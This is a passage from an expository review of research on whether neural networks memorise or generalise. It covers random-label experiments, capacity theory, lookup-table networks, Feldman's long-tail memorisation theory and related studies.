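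Regularisation did not prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The evidence that regularisation is not enough is weaker than the evidence that it is not necessary. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. None of the listed random-label results came from training with data augmentation, which improved ImageNet test accuracy more than weight decay did. Augmentation should make random labels harder to store, because the network has to give the same arbitrary label to every crop of an image.

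### A network that can store any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any n different inputs in d dimensions, matching any n target outputs exactly.

In their construction, all n hidden neurons have the same input weights a and differ only in their thresholds bⱼ. For an input z, the network computes

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a · z − bⱼ, 0).

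There are d numbers in a, n thresholds and n readout weights wⱼ, which makes 2n + d.

We choose a so that the weighted sums xᵢ = a · zᵢ are all different, which almost any direction achieves, and number the samples in increasing order of xᵢ. We then put one threshold just before each sample, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Sample i switches on only neurons 1 to i. If we write the neurons' outputs as a matrix A with one row per sample, so that Aᵢⱼ = max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0), then every entry above the diagonal is zero and every entry on it is positive. Such a matrix has an inverse, so the equation Aw = y has a solution for any labels y.

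Take three samples at positions 1, 3 and 5 on the line, thresholds at 0, 2 and 4, and labels +1, −1 and +1. The equations are

w₁ = 1,
3w₁ + w₂ = −1,
5w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ = 1,

which give w₁ = 1, w₂ = −4 and w₃ = 8. Each new label fixes one new weight. If the third label were −1, w₃ would be 6 and the other two weights would stay the same.

The codes of the three samples are 100, 110 and 111. A network built this way gives every sample its own pattern, so its redundancy ratio is 0. Its outputs for new inputs are not meaningful. For example, an input at position 4 gets the output 4 − 8 = −4 only because of where it falls along an arbitrary direction.

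For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, 2n + d is 102,352. The small Inception network has 16 times as many parameters. A deeper version of the construction spreads the neurons over k layers, and the number in each layer grows as n/k. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiments show that ordinary training finds such weights, but nothing suggests that they resemble the ones in the proof.

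### Which explanations this defeats

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalisation by the limited capacity of the model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class of functions is small enough for the amount of data, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. One measure of the size of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible labelling. The construction above can give every labelling to n inputs, so a network large enough to contain it has a VC dimension of at least n. With n training samples, a guarantee based on VC dimension then gives no useful bound on the true error.

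The random-label experiment measures what training reaches, not everything a network could express. It therefore tests a possible defence of the theory, that training may reach only a small part of what the network could express and that this part determines its effective capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable set were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small even for random labels. Random labels on new images cannot be predicted, so a small gap would require high training error as well, but the networks fit the random labels in training.

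Rademacher complexity, another measure of capacity, almost describes the experiment. For a class H and inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

R(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. In words, label the inputs by coin flips, find the function that agrees best with the flips, and average over many sets of flips. A class that can match every set has a complexity of 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on the error rate is trivial. Zhang and colleagues infer a value near 1 from their results and did not measure it, since their experiments used ten or a thousand classes and not two.

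The uniform stability of a training algorithm is the most that replacing one training sample can change the result. It does not depend on how the labels are distributed, so it is the same for true and random labels and cannot explain why only the network trained on true labels generalises. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that a quantity that is the same on real and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. A count of occupied activation patterns can therefore be a good measure only if it differs between the two.

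The theory is a set of theorems, so the experiment does not refute it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theory's guarantees are worst-case, covering every possible source of data, so a network without a guarantee may still do well on the data it is given. They also cite Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label results do not rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how far samples lie from the decision boundary.

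### Being able to memorise

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise, but not that networks trained on real labels merely memorise. Their wording on this point became more cautious. In the preprint, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) suspected that successful networks "may very well make use of massive memorization", intertwined with learning in the traditional sense. In the published version, they dropped this and concluded that the models are "in principle rich enough to memorize the training data". They kept the weaker wording in the 2021 version.

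Zhang and colleagues' simplest example shows why the stronger conclusion does not follow. A kernel method predicts from a weighted sum over the training samples, in which similar samples count for more. The weights α solve Kα = y, where K is the matrix of similarities between training images. If K has an inverse, this equation has a solution for any labels y, so the method can store arbitrary labels just as a network can. On the true labels of MNIST, Zhang and colleagues solved it exactly, with no regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2%.

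The random-label result shows that high training accuracy is not evidence of learning, and it rules out several explanations of why networks generalise. It doesn't show whether networks also memorise real data, and testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

### Training samples stored as attractors

Researchers have shown that some autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, store their training samples as attractors. An autoencoder with far more parameters than it needs can learn to map every training sample exactly to itself. Its output can then be fed back in as the next input, over and over. A training sample is an attractor if this process converges to it from every starting point close enough to it. This is guaranteed if, at the sample, every eigenvalue of the matrix of the network's derivatives is below 1 in absolute value, because small deviations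 then die out over repeated steps.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder with ten layers of 1,024 neurons on 500 small ImageNet photographs until the error was below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs were attractors. When they applied the network repeatedly to damaged versions of the photographs, it often restored the originals, even with half of the image missing. They then started from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of pure noise, and found no attractors other than the training images.

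Another of their autoencoders stored 2,000 MNIST digits. Given a test digit, it could return a close likeness, as if it had learned to reproduce digits in general. But when each output was fed back in as the next input, the sequence ended at a training digit, so a single pass can fail to show that a network has stored its training examples.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguish this from interpolation, because a function can fit its training samples exactly without offering any way to recover them. They prove that, for the usual kinds of smooth neuron, infinitely many weight settings reproduce a sample without making it an attractor. The attractors must therefore come from the solutions that training tends to find. They can prove this only for a single training sample and special starting weights, but in their experiments attractors appeared with six types of neuron, including ReLU, in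 every setting where the error became low enough.

The network works like a similarity search, in that a damaged copy of a stored image still retrieves the original. On the 500 photographs, its recovery rate was very close to that of a search for the nearest training image, although a two-dimensional example showed that the image it retrieves isn't always the nearest by ordinary distance.

It is unclear how far these results apply to classifiers. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the sample itself, which pushes it to keep every detail, while a classifier only has to produce one label out of ten. Storing samples also took a large network. One with six layers of 512 neurons stored only 12 of 100 MNIST digits as attractors, and storing 99 took 31 layers. The 500-photograph network used neurons that compute cos x − x, which have no on and off states, so there are no activation patterns to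 count. The experiment does show that ordinary training can turn a network into a memory even if nobody designed it to be one.

### The reply: real data are not noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues accept that networks can memorise noise, but argue that they treat real data differently. They reason that brute-force memorisation ignores what samples have in common, so it should work equally well on all of them. If a network fits some samples much more easily than others, it must therefore be using patterns. They define memorisation informally, as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and look for ways in which training on real data differs.

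One experiment trained an MLP for one epoch from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 samples. With real data, many samples were consistently right or consistently wrong. When noise replaced the images, the error rates varied about as much as they would by chance if all samples were equally hard. Real images with random labels fit this pattern less well, which suggests that the network used some shared structure in the images even when the labels had none.

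Next they measured how much each sample influences training. The loss sensitivity of a sample x is the size of the derivative ∂Lₜ/∂x, averaged over training, where Lₜ is the loss after t updates. It is high when a small change to the sample would have changed the later loss a lot. In a small network trained on 1,000 reduced MNIST digits, a few samples had high sensitivity and the rest had little. With random data, almost every sample had high sensitivity, as expected if the network had to store each one separately. The difference remained when every sample had its own class, so that the network had to tell all 1,000 apart with both real and random data.

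Their third measure, the critical sample ratio, concerns the complexity of the learned function. It is the share of held-out samples for which the predicted class changes somewhere within a tiny box around the sample (0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255). The ratio is high when decision boundaries run close to much of the data. On CIFAR-10, it was much higher for networks trained on random images or labels than for those trained on real data.

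The most influential result came from training networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted much of the training set. As the network then fitted the wrong labels, accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose sharply. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

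Finally, they compared regularisers by how well a network could still fit random CIFAR-10 labels and how well it did on held-out images after training on real labels. Dropout was the most effective. It could greatly reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on held-out images, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks generalise without regularisation, but it suggests that networks fit real and random labels differently enough for dropout to hinder fitting random labels more.

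The argument is weakest in its premise that a memorising algorithm treats all samples alike. k-NN, which Arpit and colleagues name as the paradigm of such an algorithm, does not. If we predict each training digit from its nearest neighbours among the others, a typical 7 surrounded by other 7s is classified correctly every time, while an odd 7 that lies among the 1s is misclassified every time. With random labels, a digit's neighbours are no guide to its label, so the distinction between typical and odd digits disappears. This is much the same contrast as in the one-epoch experiment, even though k-NN only stores samples. A network made entirely of lookup tables also has more trouble storing random data than real data, which raises the same doubt about the premise.

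The easy and hard samples are strong evidence against exact lookup, in which a sample's neighbours are irrelevant, but much weaker evidence against storage that works by similarity. The order of learning is harder to reconcile with memorisation, because a network that gives mislabelled images their correct class before it stores the wrong one has at first stored something other than the labels.

### Patterns first, with exceptions

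Later work has confirmed that order in many settings. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), MLPs were trained on partly wrong labels. After five epochs, they assigned the correct class to 96% of the mislabelled samples when a fifth of the labels were corrupted, and to 83% when four-fifths were. By then they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen.

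The order has practical uses. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for training on unreliable labels rely on the small-loss rule, which treats samples whose loss stays low as probably labelled correctly.

But networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks trained on addition modulo 113 fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones at the start of training. The same happened on MNIST with a three-layer network, so the arithmetic task isn't the whole explanation. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the entire training set. The proposed reason is that a mislabelled sample can then influence the weights more than a correctly labelled one. Arpit and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch.

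### Does a memorising network store its labels one by one?

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, ask whether networks trained on random labels work like lookup tables. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starts on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they became increasingly confident but disagreed more and more. For a given new image, the networks' predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images.

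This rules out the possibility that every memorising network gives a new image the label of the closest training image under the same measure of closeness, because the 20 networks would then agree. Each network could still use a different measure that depends on its starting weights.

Their other result counts against independent storage. If a network stored each label separately, the number of times it had to see an image before storing its label shouldn't depend on how many other images there were, or should rise as they competed for space. Instead it fell. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images closely followed

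t₉₅(n) = a + b/n,

with b between 72,000 and 78,000 in all the tasks. For random labels, a was 34.7. Taking b as 75,000, a network needs about 59 epochs for 3,125 images and about 36 for 50,000. For true labels, a was 10.3. The fall also occurred with random pixels, as long as the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed, so it doesn't depend on anything that natural images have in common. Attri and Guth do not know the mechanism.

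Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger sets of noisy data take more epochs to fit, and used this as evidence that networks extract patterns from real data. The two studies used different architectures and kinds of noise. The disagreement may also arise because Attri and Guth's timing results come from wide networks with spare capacity, while their narrower ones often failed to store the larger sets. Either way, training time on noise is a less reliable sign of memorisation than it seemed in 2017.

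### Both at once

Recent work has increasingly dropped the assumption that a network must either memorise or generalise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained networks on modular addition with 80% wrong labels. The networks did poorly on new sums because they had to reproduce the errors. But one frequency dominated each neuron's weights, as in the known exact solution for a related kind of network. When the researchers kept only that frequency, test accuracy became nearly perfect, so the networks had learned the rule and the memorised errors had only masked it. The method requires knowing in advance what the rule looks like, and selecting the most important neurons instead recovered much less.

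Something similar happens when no rule is known. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, can generalise better than the memorising network. So a network with poor test accuracy may still have learned something that generalises.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that memorisation can hinder generalisation but in some cases helps it. The paper measures memorisation by adding extra outputs that try to predict a random label assigned to each sample while the network trains on its normal task. The better these outputs predict the labels, the more information about individual samples the layer they read must contain.

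In the model that Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) present in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, a fixed rule determines most of the labels, and a fraction ε are random "facts". A learner must both generalise, by applying the rule to new inputs, and memorise, by recalling the facts. They solved the model mathematically for kernel methods and for networks whose first layer stays random. Enough spare capacity lets a learner do both, but for many kernels the amount of regularisation that is best for the rule worsens recall of the facts. In an experiment based on CIFAR-10, this conflict persisted for fixed kernels and was much weaker for representations learned by deeper networks.

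## The view that memorising can itself generalise

k-NN only stores samples, yet it does well on new MNIST digits. This challenges much of the argument over random labels, which treats memorising and learning as mutually exclusive. But the experimenter gives k-NN a distance measure that determines which images count as similar, so one could argue that the generalisation comes from the distance measure rather than from memorising. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) removed the distance measure and asked how much a system can learn if it can only memorise.

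### A network made of lookup tables

The building block is a lookup table with k binary inputs and 2ᵏ rows, one for each string of k bits. Training consists of counting how many samples with each string have label 0 and how many have label 1. For each string, the table outputs the more common label. If the counts are equal, as they are in rows that no sample reached, the output is chosen at random once and then kept.

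No other function of the same k bits can be more accurate than this rule on the training samples. Adding inputs can raise the table's training accuracy but never lower it, even if the inputs are pure noise.

A single table that read all 784 pixels of a black-and-white MNIST image would be an ordinary hash table. Nearly all of its 2⁷⁸⁴ rows would be empty, so it would label almost every new image at random. Chatterjee instead arranged many small tables in layers. Each table in the first layer reads k randomly chosen pixels, and each table in a later layer reads k randomly chosen tables from the layer before. These connections stay fixed during training, which proceeds one layer at a time. Every table in every layer counts how often each of its input patterns occurs with each final label. Once a layer has its counts, its outputs become the inputs of the next. The method doesn't use gradient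 descent, search or a distance measure.

Chatterjee illustrates the method with seven training samples that have three input bits, x₀x₁x₂. A single table that reads all three bits gets these counts:

| Input | Label 0 | Label 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 (coin toss) |

It gets five of the seven samples right. No function could do better, because the samples at 000 have conflicting labels, as do those at 110. The other four rows are empty.

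Now take a network of three tables with two inputs each. P reads x₀ and x₁, Q reads x₀ and x₂, and R reads the outputs of P and Q. Each cell gives the count for label 0, the count for label 1 and the output:

| Row | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 3 → 1 | 1, 2 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0 → 1 (toss) | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → toss |
| 10 | 1, 0 → 0 | 2, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → toss |
| 11 | 1, 1 → 1 (toss) | 0, 0 → 1 (toss) | 1, 3 → 1 |

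This network also gets five of the seven right, but it can do more with a new input. For 010, the single table has only a coin toss. In the network, Q does not read x₁, so it treats 010 as 000 and outputs 1 on the evidence of three samples. P's toss happened to come out as 1 too, so R looks in row 11, where four samples give the answer 1. (Had P's toss come out as 0, R would have landed in an empty row.)

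Each table does exact lookup on the bits it reads, but it reads so few bits that different inputs share a row. The network as a whole therefore behaves more like a similarity hash. Chatterjee describes each table as a trivial locality-sensitive hash in which only identical strings count as close.

### The best size for a table

Chatterjee's main task, Binary-MNIST, was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The network had five layers of 1,024 tables and one output table. With eight inputs per table, it classified 89% of the training images and 87% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The tables' average training accuracy rose from 61% in the first layer to 88% in the fifth. Different random wirings gave almost the same result.

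Changing the number of inputs changes how many images share a row. The third column, 60,000 divided by the number of rows, is only a rough guide because images fill the rows unevenly.

| Inputs per table | Rows | Images per row | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,750 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
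| 6 | 64 | 938 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Test accuracy peaks at 0.90 with 12 inputs, when the network fits 99% of the training set. With 16 inputs, each table has more rows than there are images. The network then fits the training set perfectly, but test accuracy falls to 0.66.

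A simpler experiment shows the same trade-off. The task was to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle, with each coordinate written as ten bits. Tables with ten inputs fitted the training points perfectly but did not recover the circle on held-out points, whereas tables with two inputs classified almost all the held-out points correctly.

At its best, the network of tables beat logistic regression (0.87) on Binary-MNIST but was well behind nearest-neighbour search (0.97) and a small convolutional network (0.98). On a similar two-way version of CIFAR-10, it reached 0.63, level with nearest-neighbour search, while a convolutional network reached 0.71.

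The last column of the table is relevant to the dispute about random labels, because the network of tables needs larger tables to fit shuffled labels than true ones. It took tables with 12 inputs to fit 0.82 of the shuffled labels, but tables with four inputs fit about as many of the true ones. Training takes two passes over the data in either case. Arpit and colleagues had taken such differences between real and random data as a sign that networks do not simply memorise. But the network of tables only counts and looks up, and it shows such a difference too, so a difference in difficulty can't prove that a network isn't memorising.

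The 12-input network also reproduces the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised, because it can fit most shuffled labels but still does well on new images when trained on true labels. Chatterjee doesn't explain why it generalises. A standard bound based on the number of possible networks limits the generalisation gap to 0.34 for two-input tables, but the bound doubles with every two extra inputs and is too large to be informative from six inputs on. Some networks of tables don't generalise, even with two-input tables.

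### Why rare samples may have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) made the stronger claim that on many datasets a learner must memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy. He divided each class into subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, can be divided by species and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail.

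Suppose a learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one sample from it. In a training set of n samples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Nothing else in the data predicts the label of such a singleton, so the learner can get it right only by memorising it. This is worth doing only if the subpopulation is common enough. If its frequency is around 1/n, storing the label will also help with about one new input in n. If it is far rarer, storing the label is practically useless. One sample doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is, so the learner has to store the useless singletons as well to benefit from the useful ones.

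Suppose n = 1,000 and the data contains 100 "atypical" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 "outlier" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. The remaining 80% of the data comes from common subpopulations. On average, the training set will contain about 37 singletons from the atypical subpopulations and 99 from the outliers. If the learner always mislabels a subpopulation whose only sample it hasn't stored, leaving out all 136 singletons adds about 3.8 percentage points to the error on new data. The atypical singletons account for 3.7 of those points and the outliers for 0.1. The learner would store only the atypical singletons if it could tell them apart from the outliers, but it has no way to do so.

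Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. When the labels are correct,

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong),

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the expectations are taken over the possible frequencies. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.28/n in the example.

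Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the samples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Getting every singleton wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. Feldman's figure for ten classes is about 7, presumably because guessing gets a tenth of them right. This is a large increase, since the best possible error in that case is about 15%.

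The argument only partly covers wrong labels. A learner should still store a singleton's doubtful label if that label is more likely than any other. But when a wrong label appears in a well-populated subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct one from the other samples, so memorising the mistake is unnecessary and can do harm. Feldman's theory can therefore explain why networks fit odd photographs, but not why they fit random labels on ordinary ones.

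The argument also assumes that the learner applies a stored photograph's label to others from the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. Storing a photograph is useful only if this happens, because photographs hardly ever repeat exactly. Nearest-neighbour rules have coupling, and so do linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough from one another. Feldman thinks deep networks probably have it too. A hash table doesn't, because it only looks up exact matches, so it would store all 136 singletons in the example and classify new photographs no better.

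### A score for memorisation

Feldman gave memorisation a definition that can be measured. The memorisation score of training sample i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on all the data) − P(correct on i after training on all the data except i).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose we train 100 networks with a certain photograph in the training set and 100 without it. If 99 of the first group and 97 of the second classify it correctly, its score is 0.02, so training on it made little difference. The numbers might be 96 and 21 for a bird at a strange angle, a score of 0.75, and 94 and 1 for a mislabelled photograph, a score of 0.93.

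The second probability, averaged over all samples, is the accuracy on held-out data. The average score therefore equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. A network with 100% accuracy on its training set and 76% on held-out data has an average score of about 0.24.

The score measures only how training on sample i affects predictions for i itself, so a high score doesn't mean that the memorisation was rote. Memorisation is rote if the score is high and i has no useful influence on any other sample. We can measure the influence of i on a test sample by taking the same difference for the test sample, comparing how often networks get it right when trained with and without i.

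### Measuring it on images

Leaving out one image at a time from the 50,000 in CIFAR-100's training set would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks gave estimates for every image. They also trained 4,000 networks for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet.

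On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised images helped test accuracy more than average, even though they included mislabelled images and outliers. But the difference is modest, and the test is indirect. It measures whether the network benefits from having an image, which isn't quite the same as benefiting from fitting its label.

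The influence estimates are closer to what the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images involved | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
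| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on one training image only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as expected if that image was the only one from its subpopulation. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

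Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets, because memorising a photograph helps if the test set contains nearly the same one. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates, and where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

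Another of their experiments shows that memorisation takes place mostly in the encoder. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its encoder, and trained 4,000 new linear readouts on random subsets. Only 38 images had a score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The readout could classify an image correctly without having seen its label, because the encoder had already placed the image close to others of its class. But the encoder had been trained on that label, so for the memorised images this placement was a result of memorisation. So when the codes of training images form neat clusters by class, some of the neatness may come from memorised labels.

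Feldman finds further support in differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training sample can change the outcome of training by much. Methods with a strong guarantee can't memorise individual labels. In results Feldman cites, they reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, while the same models without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. However, private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

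### Storing facts that help with nothing else

In Feldman's theory, memorising a sample can help a learner predict similar ones. Memorising a fact in the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues doesn't help in this way, because each fact's label is random. The model therefore tests the weaker claim that a learner can memorise arbitrary exceptions without learning the rule less well.

The inputs are random vectors with d coordinates, and the rule labels each input with the sign of a fixed weighted sum of its coordinates. A fraction ε of the training labels are facts. Nothing in the training data marks which ones, so the learner can't distinguish them from ordinary label noise, but it still has to recall them.

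A linear classifier can't do well on both. If it found the rule's weights exactly, it would get about half of the facts wrong, because they have nothing to do with the rule. A kernel method has more room. In this model, its performance depends on only two properties of the kernel, the size of its linear part, μ₁, which picks up the rule, and the size of its nonlinear part, μ⋆, which can fit individual samples. Any kernel with a nonlinear part recalls every fact as the regularisation goes to zero. When training minimises the squared error, the same predictor also applies the rule as well as any of these kernel methods can if

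μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

With 10% facts, this ratio is about 1.03. If the ratio is higher, the method can reach the best error on the rule only with regularisation, which makes it forget some facts. If it is lower, the method recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately. The kernel of an infinitely wide layer of random ReLU neurons has a ratio of about 1.66, so it must forget some facts to reach the best error on the rule.

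When facts make up 10% of the data and there are about 2.2 samples per coordinate, a kernel with the right ratio recalls everything and gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong. No method could get below 20.1%. The kernel's disadvantage grows with more data, however. With α samples per coordinate, the error of these kernel methods shrinks as 1/√α, while the lowest possible error shrinks as 1/α. Farné and colleagues leave open whether some neural network could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

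Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 6,144 training images. Telling cats from dogs was the rule, and 1,228 cars with random labels were the facts. They trained convolutional networks without regularisation, froze the encoders, and fitted new linear readouts with varying amounts of regularisation. With a random, untrained encoder, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs got a substantial fraction of the car labels wrong. A trained two-layer network did better on both the new images and the car labels, but there was still a trade-off between them. With a trained four-layer network, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs also gave every car its random label.

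This shows that a trained encoder can keep the rule and the exceptions available at the same time. Farné and colleagues caution that it doesn't show depth alone is responsible. The image task is also easier than the mathematical model in one respect. In the model, facts and rule samples come from the same distribution, so a stored fact lies among inputs that follow the rule. In the image task, all the facts are cars and the test images are cats and dogs, so a network that separates cars from animals can store anything about the cars without affecting its test results.

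### Memory as a separate part

In an ordinary network, the stored samples and the learned rule are in the same weights. *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts them in separate parts. The first part is a small network trained in the usual way. The second part only stores that network's residual on each training sample, which is the difference between the correct answer and the network's output. For a new input, a k-NN search finds the training samples that are closest in the network's own representation, and a weighted average of their residuals is added to the network's output.

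On CIFAR-100, this method raised the test accuracy of a small ResNet from 56.46% to 59.66%. The memory corrected the network's predictions for 5.89% of the test images and made correct predictions wrong for 2.70%. Many corrections involved fine distinctions, such as a rose that the network had misclassified as a poppy. The method also raised a small language model's next-token accuracy from 38.01% to 40.87%. These gains are for networks too small to fit their training data, and a network that already fits it all has no residuals to store.

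ResMem is a clear case of stored labels improving predictions on new data. However, it relies on an encoder trained on other samples to find the right neighbours, so the improvement comes partly from the encoder.

Fitting the training set arbitrarily gives no such benefit. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied networks that fit every training label, assuming a minimum distance between the two classes. They proved that for almost any such data distribution, there is a network with roughly √N parameters that fits all N samples but fails to generalise, however large N is. They also proved that a network must be at least as wide as the number of input features to generalise on every distribution. This width requirement is a worst-case result, and real images can be much easier than the worst distribution. The MLPs of He and colleagues had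 at most 100 neurons in a layer and still did well on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels.

Yu and colleagues give a procedure that builds a memorising network in a reasonable time, and they prove that the network generalises if there are enough samples. For some distributions, though, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The networks have far more parameters than they need to fit the data. This is consistent with the experience that spare capacity helps, although the theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent.

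### Has "memorising" been stretched?

An obvious objection is that the systems described as "memorising" in these results pool information from many samples, which is what most people mean by learning. The objection applies most clearly to Chatterjee's tables. A table with eight inputs has 256 rows for 60,000 images, so a typical row holds a majority vote among hundreds of images and no record of any individual one. Test accuracy collapsed when the tables became large enough to keep images separate. On this reading, the experiment shows that generalisation comes from pooling samples rather than storing them individually.

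Feldman's score supports the objection. Its average equals the generalisation gap, which is only about 0.02 with eight inputs, 0.09 with 12 and 0.34 with 16. By this measure, the eight-input network, which is meant to show "memorisation" generalising, barely memorises. The step from eight to 12 inputs fits Chatterjee's view better, because memorisation and test accuracy rise together. But larger tables can also represent more complicated features, so the extra memorisation may not be what raised the accuracy.

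The objection has less force against Feldman's definition of memorisation, which doesn't involve sharing. A label counts as memorised if the network gets it right only because that sample was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang found hundreds of training images that meet this condition and also change the network's answer on a similar test image. In those cases the network has memorised a label in this strict sense and generalised from it. In Feldman's theory, the outliers aren't useful, but a learner stores them because it can't tell them apart from useful singletons.

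Storing exceptions separately may also protect the features that the other samples share. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which differs from other birds in many ways. Fitting the penguin with the same features as other birds might distort those features, which a network can avoid by storing it separately. The four-layer network of Farné and colleagues is consistent with this idea, since it stored over a thousand arbitrary labels without performing worse on the rule.

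Even so, a memorised sample can help with a new one only if the network treats the two as similar, and it has to learn that similarity from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang's counts also suggest that the effect is limited. About 3% of ImageNet test images and 9% of CIFAR-100 test images depended noticeably on a particular memorised image. The true shares could be higher, because their method would miss a test image that depends a little on each of many memorised samples. But the network's accuracy on most test images probably rests mainly on features that many training samples share.

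## The view that fitting every sample can be harmless: double descent

By Feldman's argument, a learner can benefit from storing unusual samples whose labels are correct. But a network trained until it fits every sample also stores unhelpful labels, including wrong ones. On the harmless-interpolation view, this need not do much harm. Infinitely many functions fit the training points perfectly, some smooth between the points and others erratic, so how well the network predicts new data depends on which of them training selects.

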